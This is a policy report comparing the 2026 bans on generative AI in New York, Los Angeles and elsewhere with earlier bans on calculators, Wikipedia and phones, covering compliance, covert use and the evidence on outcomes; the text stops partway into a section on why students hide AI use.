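# What past bans on calculators, Wikipedia, the internet and phones predict about bans on AI

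## What counts as a ban, and which AI bans are in force

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. OpenAI released the best-known example, the chatbot ChatGPT, in November 2022, and the first American school districts blocked it within weeks. Employers, scientific publishers and a few governments followed with restrictions. Some of those rules have since lapsed, and others have become stricter. In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States announced one-year bans that together cover nearly a million students.

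People arguing about AI bans often cite older bans. Schools once barred calculators from exams and Wikipedia from footnotes, employers blocked their staff from parts of the internet, and many school systems now forbid phones. Critics of AI bans usually point to calculators, which schools later required, while supporters point to phones. When New York announced its ban, State Senator Jabari Brisport, a former teacher, said that "we took too long to respond" to what social media and smartphones were doing to young people (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*). Whether either comparison is a guide to AI depends on what the old rules forbade and whether anyone enforced them, and the word "ban" is too imprecise to convey either.

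### Kinds of ban

In this report, a ban is a rule by which an institution or government forbids a technology, or some use of it, to people under its authority. An access ban blocks or removes the tool itself, as when a school has students seal their phones in locked pouches until the last bell or an office network blocks Facebook. A conduct ban leaves the tool within reach but forbids using it, or using it for some purpose. A law against texting while driving is a conduct ban, since the driver still has the phone and is deterred only by the chance of a fine.

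A soft ban is a conduct ban that nobody monitors and that carries no penalty, like a waiting-room sign asking visitors not to make calls. A moratorium is a ban with a stated end date, usually meant to allow time for study, as when a town stops issuing vacation-rental permits for a year while it works out its rules. A moratorium can also be an access ban or a soft ban, since the end date doesn't determine how the ban works.

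People also respond to these rules in different ways. Circumvention means getting round an access ban by technical means, such as a personal phone or a VPN (a service that disguises which sites a device is visiting). Covert use is continued use that people hide from whoever imposed the ban. Substitution means giving up the tool and turning to something else, which may be better or worse for the user. In discussions of offices, shadow AI means AI tools that people use for work without their employer's approval. Many employers have never forbidden any AI tools, so a figure for shadow AI doesn't measure disobedience.

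### The school bans of 2026

New York City has the most detailed rule. For the 2026–27 school year, it bans software with generative AI that students use themselves, from the city's program for two-year-olds through eighth grade. The NYC Mayor's Office says the rule affects nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of enrollment. Companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, are banned in every grade. The city also blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 but lifted the block within months. Stan (2026) pointed out in *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did* that under the new rule the district is removing software instead of issuing guidance, which makes the measure an access ban as well as a moratorium.

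Any New York City high school may apply to join five pilots, but they are limited to five classes per school and 50,000 students citywide, and each student may take part in only one. New York City Public Schools expects participating students to spend 15 minutes a week on Quill for reading and writing, 20 minutes on Edia for math, or one class period on a project course from Intel. Every high school student also takes two 45-minute lessons on how AI works and where it goes wrong.

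Anyone who later measures the ban's effect will have to account for its exceptions. Students with disabilities keep their assistive technology, English learners keep the tools they need, and students in career courses may use AI under supervision. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, but not to grade, monitor behavior or decide on promotion, so the policy also contains a conduct ban on staff. A coalition of students, parents, teachers and officials will deliver recommendations in April 2027.

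The mayor's office called this the nation's broadest moratorium. Hours later Los Angeles Unified, the second-largest district, confirmed one that covers every grade and an estimated 378,000 students. *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, LAist) reports that a web filter called Lightspeed stops district laptops from opening any site or app it classes as an AI tool, and that tablets have a comparable block. Previously, students 13 and over could use approved tools after a course in digital citizenship, a district spokesperson told K-12 Dive. The change surprised school board members, and Kelly Gonez, who chairs the board's AI committee, said she did not expect the pause to last forever. Her committee meets until April 2027, the same month New York's coalition reports.

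The Los Angeles filter covers the district's equipment, and it covers a personal laptop only if the student signs in there with a district profile. Dale found no policy against doing schoolwork with AI on a private device, so a fourteen-year-old who finishes an essay with ChatGPT on a parent's computer gets around the ban without breaking a rule.

Search engines were a harder problem because Google now places an AI-written summary above its results by default. Los Angeles began with a soft ban, telling students not to interact with the summary, but Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, pointed out that students cannot "unsee" an answer. Within three months, by early December, the district had moved to an access ban by filtering the summaries out, according to Kelleher (2026), in *Parents Push Limits on AI, Screens*.

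The difficulty of defining an AI ban goes beyond this episode. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor whom Klein interviewed, said that generative AI is now built into slide software, graphics tools, translation programs and some predictive text, and that a district announcing a "ban" probably means turning off chatbots and the tools that write essays or solve math problems. Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group, called this a "lazy argument" for giving up on bans. She has a point, since a rule can do good without covering everything. But the share of students who obey an AI ban will depend on whether glancing at a Google summary counts as use, and nobody will be able to interpret the results of a survey that leaves this vague.

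Chicago has no moratorium, although it is often listed with New York and Los Angeles, as in Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). Illinois Families for Public Schools, a parent advocacy group, asked every candidate in the November 2026 school board election to pledge to support a three-year moratorium on generative AI, along with limits on screen time and biometric data collection. By the start of September, 23 of 45 candidates had signed, according to Chalkbeat's *Chicago school board candidates sign pledge to ban AI use in schools* (2026). The article describes the proposed ban as covering educators as well as students, which would go well beyond New York's rule.

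A board member's signature does not guarantee a vote for a moratorium. Debby Pope, a board member who signed, told Chalkbeat that an outright ban might make it harder to teach children who already use AI. Ellen Rosenfeld, who ran unopposed and did not sign, questioned how much jurisdiction the board had to impose one. In late August, the parent group's *Comments at the Aug. 27th Chicago Board of Education meeting* counted 12 of the 21 sitting members as committed, a majority, but Kelleher had no moratorium to report in early December. District officials promised only to filter AI summaries out of Google Search, as Los Angeles had done, and to work on a policy. A moratorium may become more likely in January 2027, when the newly elected board takes its seats. *Who will lead Chicago's first fully elected school board?* (Koumpilova, 2026) reported that Jessica Biggs had declared victory in the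 race for president, and the group's scorecard, *CPS Board Candidates*, lists her as a signer.

### Other countries, and other institutions

In June 2026, three months before New York acted, Norway's government announced that pupils in grades 1 to 7, aged 6 to 13, should as a general rule not use AI from the new school year, while those aged 14 to 16 could do so cautiously under a teacher, KSL reported. According to Universal-Sci, the government told its education directorate to publish this as a set of national recommendations. Headlines called it a ban, but recommendations with a "general rule" in them look more like a soft ban on schools. It may still work, because a seven-year-old in class mostly uses what the teacher hands out, so teachers are the ones who have to comply.

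Elsewhere the rules vary. Japan's 2023 guidelines call for special caution with children under 13 and treat AI-generated schoolwork as cheating, according to The Decoder. Denmark's recommendations are more permissive. As summarized by the European education network Eurydice, they advise schools to use generative AI where it suits an educational purpose, discuss with pupils when they may use it, and keep parents informed. The European Union's AI Act has little bearing on these rules because, as Stan observed, it regulates AI that schools use on pupils, such as grading software, and not AI that pupils use themselves. Universities mostly rely on conduct bans. For example, the law school at the University of California, Berkeley, decided to forbid AI in nearly all graded work from the summer of 2026, except for research.

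Some employers, publishers and governments have restricted AI. Samsung told staff in 2023 to stop using generative AI on company devices after engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. The *Science* journals forbade AI-generated text in January 2023 and began to accept it, with disclosure, that November. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI in March 2023 to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy for about four weeks.

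These rules are still exceptions. In an NPR/Ipsos poll that Axios cited, more than half of American teachers said their school had given them no guidance on AI.

### When a ban lowers harm

A ban that stops most people from using a technology may lead the rest to hide their use, and hidden use can be worse than open use. A company's security checks don't cover a worker's private account. A pupil who hides their use of a chatbot can't ask the teacher whether the chatbot's answer was right. A simple calculation shows how much worse hidden use has to be to cancel the ban's benefit.

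Let *u* be the number of people who used the tool before the ban and *c* the number who carry on covertly. Count the harm of one open user as 1 unit, and the harm of one hidden user as *k* units. Total harm is *u* before the ban and *c* × *k* after it, so the ban lowers harm only when

*k* < *u* / *c*.

The break-even ratio is *u*/*c*. If 20 students in a class use a chatbot for homework and 5 continue in secret after a ban, the ratio is 4, so the ban reduces harm if each hidden user causes less than four times as much harm as an open one. If 16 continue, the ratio is 1.25, and the ban increases harm if each hidden user causes more than 1.25 times as much.

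So far the tool has done nobody any good, which few people believe of AI. Suppose each open user also gets a benefit *b*, in the same units, and that hidden users keep theirs. Those who stop lose it, and the net gain from the ban becomes

(*u* − *c* × *k*) − *b* × (*u* − *c*).

In the class with 5 holdouts, a benefit of half a unit lowers the largest tolerable *k* from 4 to 2.5. If the benefit equals the harm, the limit is 1, and the ban can help only if secrecy makes use safer. People who disagree about a ban often disagree about *b* but exchange evidence about *c*.

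If a technology is spreading fast, counting users before the ban makes the ratio understate what the ban prevented, because more people would have started using it in the following year. The value of *k* depends on who keeps using the tool as well as on the fact that they hide it. These people may be the heaviest users, or they may use the tool less because hiding is a nuisance, in which case *k* could fall below 1. The calculation should also include substitution, since a student who gives up the chatbot and copies from a classmate is still doing harm.

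### Measuring what a ban did

Each of those difficulties involves what would have happened without the ban, which nobody can observe. Researchers estimate it from a comparison group, most often using difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group under a ban with the change in a similar group without one.

In an invented example, Town A bans phones in its schools and Town B does not. Over the year, Town A's average test score rises from 60 to 66 and Town B's from 62 to 66. Difference-in-differences subtracts Town B's rise of 4 points from Town A's rise of 6, giving an estimated effect of 2 points. Looking only at Town A would give an estimate of 6 points, and comparing only the two towns' final scores would give zero.

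The subtraction assumes that Town A's scores would also have risen by 4 points without the ban. If Town A hired tutors that same year, the 2 points include their effect too. If it adopted the ban because its scores had begun to slip, they might have risen less than Town B's without the ban, in which case 2 is too low. Researchers usually check whether the two groups' scores moved together in the years before the ban, which helps but cannot prove that they would have continued to.

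Two points on one test can't be compared directly with five points on another, so studies convert their results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. On a typical test, about two-thirds of pupils score within one SD of the mean. If the SD in both towns is 20 points, the phone ban's effect of 2 points is 0.1 SD, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the ranking past about 4 in every 100 classmates. Effects above 0.2 SD are uncommon in large school trials, so 0.1 SD from a measure as cheap as a phone rule would be worth having. An average of 0.1 SD can consist of 0.2 SD for half the pupils and nothing for the others, so many studies of bans report results for weaker and stronger pupils separately.

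## Four views of what the record shows

Few people arguing over AI in schools can cite a comparison group yet, so they argue from the older bans instead. They reach roughly four conclusions. Some think the older bans failed and that schools should teach AI and set rules for its use. Others think bans worked wherever institutions enforced them. Supporters of a moratorium want time to collect evidence and to make suppliers change their products. Several researchers doubt that calculators, Wikipedia or phones are much of a guide to AI.

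Many people hold more than one of these views. Randi Weingarten leads the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with 1.8 million members. Education International's *Devices down, eyes up, hands-on* (2026) excerpts a May 2026 speech in which she called for elementary schools to keep AI away from students, and for a total ban on companion chatbots until at least age 16. In the same speech she said, "I'm not calling for an AI ban or a Chromebook bonfire." She seems to mean that she doesn't want AI out of every classroom, since keeping it from all elementary students is a ban in the ordinary sense of the word.

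### Bans fail, so teach the tool

Districts can't filter the phones in pupils' pockets, so a ban stops only the AI use that a teacher could have seen. CoSN, an association of school technology leaders, says in *From Risk to Readiness* that "opting out of AI does not stop its use" but does remove adult guidance. Illingworth (2026) argued in *My Six-Year-Old Told Me to Say No to AI* that a ban takes away only "the supervised, teacher-visible version of a tool". Palfi (2026), who runs the education company imagi and so has an interest in the answer, added in *I've visited school districts from Tennessee to NYC* that unsupervised use widens the skills gap that schools ought to be closing. Klein thought that switching AI off for a whole district might be impossible even inside school.

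In terms of the break-even ratio, these writers expect *c* to stay close to *u* and *k* to rise well above 1. A ban would then make things worse even if the tool is bad for children, so the argument can persuade people who dislike AI.

There are also two arguments that bans are unfair to poorer children, and they partly conflict. In *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*, Klein (2026) interviewed Jean-Claude Brizard, a former New York teacher and principal who now heads Digital Promise, a nonprofit concerned with technology and equity. Brizard called New York City's ban a "knee-jerk reaction". He expects better-off children to learn AI at home while poorer children go without it, so "the poor kids in New York City will be the ones who will suffer". Illingworth worries instead that poorer children will keep using AI with nobody to help them. He cites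 a Pew survey from late 2024 in which 31% of Black teenagers and 31% of Hispanic teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, against 22% of White teenagers. Race is a rough stand-in for income, but those figures fit Illingworth's argument better than Brizard's.

Janice Jackson, who used to run Chicago's schools, has a narrower objection. She told Axios that a sweeping ban may remove tools that help students with special needs or those learning English. New York's exceptions for both groups partly address her concern.

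People who hold this view tend to see reactions to the older technologies as a series of panics. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has called ChatGPT "a calculator for words". *Generative AI is not a 'calculator for words'* (Rodriguez Louro, 2025) quotes him imitating the calculator's critics: "We've got to ban these because people will just cheat on their homework." In the Fordham Institute's *Bans aren't the answer* (2026), Emily Freitag imagines people asking "Are you for or against electricity?" in 1889, and the same question about atomic energy in 1953 and the World Wide Web in 1995. Atomic energy fits this comparison poorly, because governments still license every reactor and Germany closed its last ones in 2023. *Class is in session* (Zeltzer, 2026), published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, cites a more direct precedent, New York City's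 first block on ChatGPT, which the city dropped after four months.

Illingworth's preferred parallel is abstinence-only sex education. In a randomized trial commissioned by the US government, the research firm Mathematica followed more than 2,000 teenagers and reported in 2007 that four such programs had no effect on whether teenagers had sex. That fits the claim that prohibition doesn't change behavior. But teenagers in the programs were also no more likely to have unprotected sex, which is some evidence against the other half of the argument, that prohibition makes hidden behavior more dangerous. And since the programs only tried to persuade, they resemble a soft ban at most.

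People still propose the alternative to bans that Cathy Davidson, a professor at Duke University, suggested in 2007. Middlebury College's history department had told students not to cite Wikipedia, and some academics wanted to ban the site outright. Davidson asked why colleges couldn't "make studying what it does and does not do" part of their research courses. INDY Week noted that she agreed with Middlebury's rule. She saw no conflict between forbidding students to cite a source and teaching them about it.

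Erin Mote's recent *Forbes* column, "The Prohibition Fallacy", makes a related argument. According to a summary by the consultancy Whiteboard Advisors, Mote argues that prohibition is the absence of governance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* proposes governing through purchasing, by requiring products to meet a school's conditions before the school buys them. Menard, in *Schools Should Judge AI by What Students Can Explain Without It*, wants different rules for a tool that writes the essay and a tool that asks a student to defend a claim. Menard also cites the NPR/Ipsos poll of 545 teachers, 78% of whom agreed that schools should teach responsible AI use. That is limited evidence against bans, because a teacher could agree and still support New York's ban, which is part of a policy that includes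 AI lessons for every high school student.

### Bans work when they bind

Defenders of bans reply that schools routinely keep things out. Alexa Avilés, a New York City Council member, and Kelly Clancy, the parent leader, wrote in City & State's *Dems and GOP agree, we need an AI moratorium* (2026) that "many technologies that exist in the world are banned from schools" and that the school system already has protocols for outside problems such as substance misuse and social media. By this reasoning, students' use of AI outside school doesn't justify supervised use in class, just as teenage drinking at parties doesn't justify schools serving beer under supervision.

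Much of New York's rule also works without any self-control from children. In the transcript *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026), council member Lincoln Restler describes dozens of complaints from parents whose children were talking to AI programs to learn to read. Six-year-olds do this because their school installed the software, so the use stops when the school switches it off, and hardly any of them would continue in secret. Ailish Brady, the mayor's education adviser, said the city would turn off the AI in such products, including the reading tutor Amira, and remove any product whose AI it could not turn off.

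The city has much less control over homework. Asked about students who cheat with AI at home, Chancellor Kamar Samuels said that schools had used AI the year before and that the policy "seeks to limit that". He was defending partial compliance, since a rule that removes AI from the school day eliminates some use, whatever students do at home. Samuels also hoped the ban would start conversations with parents about home use, as he said the phone ban had. When another reporter asked about punishment for students who used AI anyway, Mayor Zohran Mamdani named none and said he trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to carry out the policy.

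Clancy wanted stricter rules than that, and complained to Klein that the city's limits on screen time after second grade were "easily ignored recommendations". People who defend bans on these grounds don't have to defend weakly enforced ones, and the failure of an unmonitored rule is poor evidence against locking phones in pouches.

Supporters of restricting AI in schools prefer phone bans as a precedent. Bloomberg (2025), in *AI won't give American children the education they need*, recalled "positive results" from removing phones from New York's schools nearly 20 years earlier, when he was mayor. He warned that AI could set students back farther than phones had. Samuels credited the current statewide phone ban with "a huge increase in conversations" at recess and in the cafeteria. Friedler and Turner Lee (2025), in *Schools Went After Cellphones. Now It's Time to Ban Generative AI*, pointed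 to better grades in districts with phone bans. They wanted schools to immediately stop students from using AI for essays, homework and coding projects, except in classes about AI itself.

Friedler and Turner Lee reverse Brizard's argument about fairness, pointing out that well-off schools in Silicon Valley restricted phones long before most others did, which left poorer children without protection. Illingworth opposes the bans but offers another argument for them, that a ban is the only measure a school can apply to every child at once. Anything subtler depends on which teacher a child gets and whether the family can pay for the better version of the tool.

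The case for children in particular rests on age. Mamdani compared AI to a kitchen: a six-year-old is too young to slice an onion or use a stove safely, and a 16-year-old is ready to learn. Emily Cherkin, a screen time consultant who teaches at the University of Washington, makes a related argument in *Doctors and education experts who studied AI's impact on the young* (Gioino, 2026). Adults who lean on AI hand over skills they already have, but for children, Cherkin said, "If they're never building skills, they have none to offload." Friedler, who teaches computer science, says she has seen this in college students. Some who relied on AI through their introductory courses ended up "staring into space at blank computer screens" in a harder course. Her impression of her own class can't show how common that is, but it is an example of the harm that defenders of bans have in mind.

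Not everyone considers phone bans a success. A national study of locked phone pouches found that they substantially reduced phone use, but that their average effects on test scores were close to zero. *The best study to date on school phone bans*, a post about the study on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, advised readers not to expect "huge educational gains, if any". It did not object to schools that want to ban phones, but it did not consider the cause worth a "major moral crusade". Supporters of bans can cite the drop in phone use and skeptics can cite the test scores, so the disagreement is about what students gained.

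### A temporary ban buys time

Others conclude from phones that schools acted too late. "It took more than 10 years to ban cell phones from schools," Leonie Haimson, who cochairs the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, told Gioino. State Senator Brisport was happy that New York was "not waiting a decade again". They want to restrict AI first and lift the restriction only if the evidence supports doing so, which puts the burden of proof on the people selling AI. Cherkin asked how parents would react if a children's hospital offered them a promising new drug and said "just trust us".

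Supporters of a pause disagree about its length. Fairplay, a child advocacy group, leads a coalition of more than 250 experts and organizations that wants five years. According to Gioino, the coalition would use that time for independent audits, a process for vetting new products, a public registry of every AI tool in schools, and regulations that don't yet exist. It would permanently ban any product that failed. Haimson, in *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, asked New York for two years, and 29 council members, from Republicans to democratic socialists, backed that figure. Mamdani chose one year. When a reporter asked why, he said the city would evaluate the results and then extend or amend the policy. David Monahan of Fairplay told Fortune (2026) that this was "a step in the right direction", but he still wanted two years.

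Even five years may be too short for conclusive research. Vital City's *What a Better Public School AI Policy Would Look Like* (2026), by a researcher who has studied education technology at Harvard and MIT, notes that Google dates from 1998, but the first peer-reviewed research with proven techniques for teaching children to tell truth from fiction online came out in 2019. The essay argues that New York's rules are too strict for older students and that politics drove them, since no important research appeared between the permissive guidance of March and the ban of September. It still calls the one-year trial the best part of the policy, provided the city publishes what it will measure. It suggests checking whether students really use Quill for 15 minutes a week and comparing essays on the same assignment from 2023 and 2027.

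The comparison with drugs is also imperfect, because a drug trial gives the drug to some of the patients, while New York's AI pilots are all in high schools. The city will have no ordinary class of ten-year-olds using AI to compare with the others. It will have to look elsewhere, perhaps to districts like Gwinnett County in Georgia, which is testing schools designed around AI, according to Vital City. Audits of privacy and security don't have this problem, because auditors can find out where a company stores its data without studying children in a classroom.

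A pause is also supposed to create leverage over suppliers. In May 2026 Weingarten told Education Week (2026) that AI companies had been slow to accept her union's safety and privacy standards because they would have to change their products. New York announced its ban on September 2. Microsoft signed a week later, and Anthropic followed on November 9 (AFT, 2026). Under the terms described in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026), Microsoft may not train its models on student data, apart from some safety-related data, and must report breaches within 72 hours. It may still "improve products" using anonymized records of how students use its tools.

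It is hard to tell how much the ban had to do with this. The AFT placed the Microsoft deal "on the heels of" New York's ban but also after "months of intense negotiations", so the ban can at most have sped up the deal. Microsoft and Anthropic were already partners, along with OpenAI, in the union's five-year, $23 million academy for training teachers. The city's purchasing may be a better test of the ban's effect. New York disabled or dropped the AI in more than 38 products, and Mamdani offered to work with companies that don't yet meet its standards, so by next summer it should be possible to count how many companies changed their products. Michael Mulgrew, who leads the AFT's New York City affiliate, told Sparks that trained teachers should go through the products "before we ever think about lifting" the moratorium.

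Brookings' *3 reasons why 'going slow to go fast' is the right approach* (2026) bases its case for delay less on research than on trust. It argues that parents don't trust the companies and that policymakers rarely succeed when schools and families work against each other. New York's draft guidance drew about 6,500 public comments. In Utah, an audit found that half of the school technology it checked did not comply with student privacy agreements. On this argument, a pause could be worthwhile even if it produced no findings about learning, as long as it left parents more willing to trust what the schools did next.

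### The record is a poor guide

Lodge, Yang and colleagues argue in *It's not like a calculator* that earlier technologies such as calculators "do not provide a suitable model" for understanding how students will use generative AI. They propose classifying the relationships a student can have with it. Rodriguez Louro, a linguist at the University of Western Australia, is more hostile to the comparison and lists five differences. The most relevant to bans are that a calculator gives one correct answer to a narrow question, while a chatbot can do a whole assignment in almost any subject and be persuasive when wrong. Rodriguez Louro also thinks the comparison suits AI companies, because "A neutral tool needs no accountability, no audits, no shared governance."

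AI may also change too fast for research to keep up. By Brisport's count, the legislators who passed New York's phone ban had more than a decade of research to draw on, and during that time the basic problem, a student looking at a screen instead of the teacher, stayed much the same. A study of how one year's chatbot affects homework may describe a product students no longer use by the time anyone reads it. Jackson made a milder version of this point to Axios, saying "the jury is still out" on the quality of each district's policy because AI is so new.

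If these writers are right, their objection applies to anyone who uses the older bans to predict what AI will do to learning. Altman couldn't rely on calculators, and Friedler and Turner Lee couldn't rely on grades after phone bans. Haimson's argument is less affected because it concerns how slowly schools acted, and schools could be slow again even if AI doesn't resemble phones.

The sceptics probably claim too much, however. Their arguments concern what AI does for its user, so they weaken forecasts of how a ban will affect learning more than forecasts of whether people will obey it. A fourteen-year-old gets round a web filter in much the same way whether it blocks Facebook or ChatGPT, and a mayor who imposes an unpopular ban hears from angry parents whichever technology it covers.

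### Questions that evidence could answer

The four views rest on different expectations about what happens after a ban, and researchers could check each of them.

1. When an institution bans a technology, what share of its users stop, and is that share larger under an access ban than under a conduct ban or a soft ban? People who want to teach AI expect few to stop in any case. Defenders of bans expect most to stop once the tool is out of reach.
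2. Does each person who carries on covertly come to more harm than before, and by more than the break-even ratio?
3. Where a ban did cut use, did the harm that prompted it also fall, compared with similar places that had no ban?
4. Do students who spend their early years without a tool do better later on work they must do unaided? When they finally get the tool, how long do they take to catch up with students who had it all along?
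5. Does the gap between richer and poorer students grow or shrink under a ban? Brizard expects it to grow, and Friedler and Turner Lee expect a ban to protect the poorer students.
6. What changes shortly before an institution lifts a ban: the evidence, the product, the people in charge, or the number of people ignoring the rule? If the ban was a moratorium, did anyone collect the evidence it was supposed to allow time for, and did suppliers alter their products while it lasted?
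7. Do bans that cover a whole country produce the same compliance and the same effects as bans in schools and workplaces?
8. Where researchers have measured the same outcome for AI and for an older technology, do the results agree? The more often they do, the less reason there is to set the older bans aside.

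## Whether rules on written work are obeyed: Wikipedia and AI

In autumn 2006, half a dozen students in Neil Waters' Japanese history class at Middlebury College in Vermont wrote that the Jesuits had supported the Shimabara Rebellion, a seventeenth-century uprising. The few Jesuits left in Japan were in hiding at the time. Waters traced the claim to Wikipedia. *Wikipedia Citations Banned at Middlebury*, a February 2007 report in The Tech, places the mistakes in exams the students had crammed for. *Academic jury still out on Wikipedia*, a 2011 follow-up in the college's student newspaper, The Middlebury Campus, places them in six final papers. The earlier account is probably right, and the difference matters because exam answers don't have footnotes.

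In January 2007 the history department voted to bar students from citing Wikipedia, though they could still read it. *A Stand Against Wikipedia* (Jaschik, 2007) reported that the professors had also discussed forbidding the site altogether. Don Wyatt, the department's chair, thought a complete ban would be wrong in principle, because it raised an issue of "freedom of access", and wasteful, because many entries had good bibliographies. He also expected students to ignore such a ban. "I'm not in the business of promulgating unenforceable edicts," he said.

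So the rule was a conduct ban on one visible act, citing Wikipedia. It was close to a soft ban, because the department set no punishments and Wyatt doubted that anyone would reject a paper over one Wikipedia footnote, though he warned that repeated ones could lead to a lower grade or a fail. But it needed no monitoring, because the citation was visible in the paper.

The rule could not have prevented the mistake that prompted it, because a student could obey it, read the same entry the night before the exam and write the same sentence about the Jesuits. The department's statement also told students that they could not point to Wikipedia, or to "any similar source that may appear in the future", as an excuse for errors. A professor can apply that without knowing what anyone read, because a wrong answer loses marks whatever its source. Professors could already mark down wrong answers, so this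 part of the statement mostly removed an excuse. It would work equally well for errors that came from a chatbot.

The department had ordered that the rule appear on every syllabus, but four years later Andrew Lind, a history major, told The Middlebury Campus that he hadn't seen it on one and that no professor had raised it in class. He supposed that teachers took it for granted. He tried to avoid Wikipedia but sometimes read it for an overview, which the department had always allowed. Fung's *Wikipedia debate carries on* reports that Amy Morsman, a history professor, told a campus forum in 2007 that history majors in advanced courses were beyond starting their research there. Lind is only one student, but he seems to have picked up the department's attitude without ever coming across its rule. Nobody seems to have counted Wikipedia footnotes in history papers before and after 2007, which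 would be the obvious test.

### Reading without citing

Larger surveys support Wyatt's prediction that students would keep reading Wikipedia. For *Lessons Learned* (2009), Head and Eisenberg sent a questionnaire to 27,666 students at Harvard, Illinois State, the University of Washington and three community colleges. About 85% of those who answered used Wikipedia when they needed background for a course assignment. The University of Washington's *UW study finds Wikipedia first stop for many student researchers* (2010) reported that 52% frequently used it for background "even if an instructor advised against it".

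The 52% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 8% of the students replied, and their average grade was a B+, so they may not be typical. The wording also doesn't make clear how many of them had received such advice, and advice is not a ban. Without a group of similar students whose instructors had no objection, we can't tell whether the warnings discouraged anyone.

In discussion groups that Head and Eisenberg held in 2008, some students described penalties for using Wikipedia that ranged from public humiliation in class to a failing grade. Most ignored the penalties, taking information from the site for their papers and leaving it off the list of works cited, according to a passage from their report quoted in The Wikipedian's *The Kids are Alright*. Most also said they didn't tell their professors. Rules about citation made this covert use easy, because leaving out a footnote takes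 less effort than adding one.

On a site run by George Mason University, a student described asking 30 classmates about Wikipedia. Eighteen said that most of their professors forbade it, and 15 of those 18 often used it anyway. If all 18 would have used it without the rule, the break-even ratio is 18/15, or 1.2. The sample is far too small to settle anything, but Wyatt feared a ratio that close to 1.

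Hidden use of Wikipedia was probably a little worse than open use. The Wikipedian pointed out that if a professor challenges a claim and learns that it came from Wikipedia, correcting the error is "a pedagogic bonus". A professor who never sees the source loses that chance. The harm from using Wikipedia was also small. Jaschik cites an analysis by Roy Rosenzweig, a historian at George Mason, who found many entries at least as accurate as those in traditional encyclopedias. These professors' rules were mostly aimed at a modest harm and did little to change it.

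Younger pupils seem to have been more obedient. School Library Journal (2019) described middle-school students who explained their reasoning aloud as they chose sources. They avoided Wikipedia because adults had told them to and because they feared for their grades. Some may have been repeating what teachers say because they were talking to an adult. School Library Journal's *Students Wary of Wikipedia But Still Use for Research, Study Finds* quoted a remark that many students call Wikipedia a poor source, "and yet it's still the number one citation on EasyBib", a website that formats references. EasyBib's users would include students whose teachers had no rule against Wikipedia, so the remark shows only that students can disapprove of it and still use it.

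Plagiarism software can detect copying without relying on what students admit. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Cheat Sites Where Students Turn to Crib Papers* (2011) reported on 33 million assignments checked by Turnitin in a year. Wikipedia was the website that matched students' text most often, with 8% of matches in secondary school and nearly 11% in college. Many papers plainly contained text copied from it. But as KQED noted, the figures don't show whether students credited the source, so we can't tell from them how many broke a rule like Middlebury's.

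At least one school district, Warren Hills in New Jersey, tried the ban that Wyatt had refused. It blocked Wikipedia on all its school computers, according to the Ars Technica report quoted in *Banning Wikipedia at school*. Officials complained that the site was too tempting because it was so easy to use. Like the Los Angeles filter on AI, the block did not affect computers at home. Nobody seems to have measured what Warren Hills pupils did next.

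*Getting a "quick fix"* followed one first-year college class through its first semester and concluded that direct and balanced guidance from instructors may work better than strict bans or silence. That is plausible, but a study of one class can't compare colleges with different rules.

### Journals that ask authors to declare AI

Middlebury banned citing Wikipedia, but students could still use it without citing it. Most academic journals with an AI policy now require authors to disclose their use of AI, but authors leave out the disclosure.

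He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, classified the AI policies of 5,114 leading journals and estimated how much AI-written text appeared in the 5.2 million papers those journals published between January 2021 and mid-2025. Their method estimates this share from statistical patterns in the writing of many papers, and it cannot show whether any one paper used AI. The share rose sharply from 2023, about as fast at journals with a policy as at journals without one. Three other detection methods found the same pattern.

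This result provides almost no evidence about whether bans on AI fail in publishing, because only 27 of the 5,114 journals forbade AI use. Another 3,556 required disclosure, 2 allowed AI without disclosure, and 1,529 had no policy that He and Bu could identify. With so few bans, He and Bu put every policy into one group, in which more than 99% of the journals required disclosure. Nearly all of those journals let authors use AI for writing and editing, so an author who polishes a paper with ChatGPT and says so in the paper has obeyed the policy.

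He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, about one in a thousand, declared AI help with the writing. The disclosure rate had risen to 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025, but by then the estimated share of AI text was about 40 times as high.

Disobedience doesn't explain all of that gap. He and Bu looked for declarations in the methods and acknowledgments sections, while a few journals collect them in a cover letter or submission form. They also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some authors wrote before their journal had a rule. The factor of 40 compares a share of text with a share of papers, which is a rough way to count authors. But the gap is wide enough to remain after large corrections for these problems. If only one in ten papers with AI text owed a declaration where He and Bu searched, four of every 40 would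 have owed one, and three of those four would still have lacked it.

Two-thirds of the declarations came from journals with an AI policy. About 70% of all the journals had one, so authors under a disclosure rule may have been no more likely to declare AI use than other authors. This comparison is uncertain because the papers that He and Bu could search in full came disproportionately from open-access publishers. He and Bu suspect that many authors don't understand the rules, and that others fear editors and reviewers will think less of their work. For authors with that fear, a disclosure rule has some of the effects of a ban.

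### Why students hide AI use

Students face stricter rules than authors do, at least on paper. Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 694 documents on generative AI from 101 American universities for *Wording Matters*. At 91 of the universities, the guidance included some rule against using AI to generate content, often for a particular course. All 101 also told students to check with their instructor, so a student can be banned from using AI in one class and encouraged to use it in the next.

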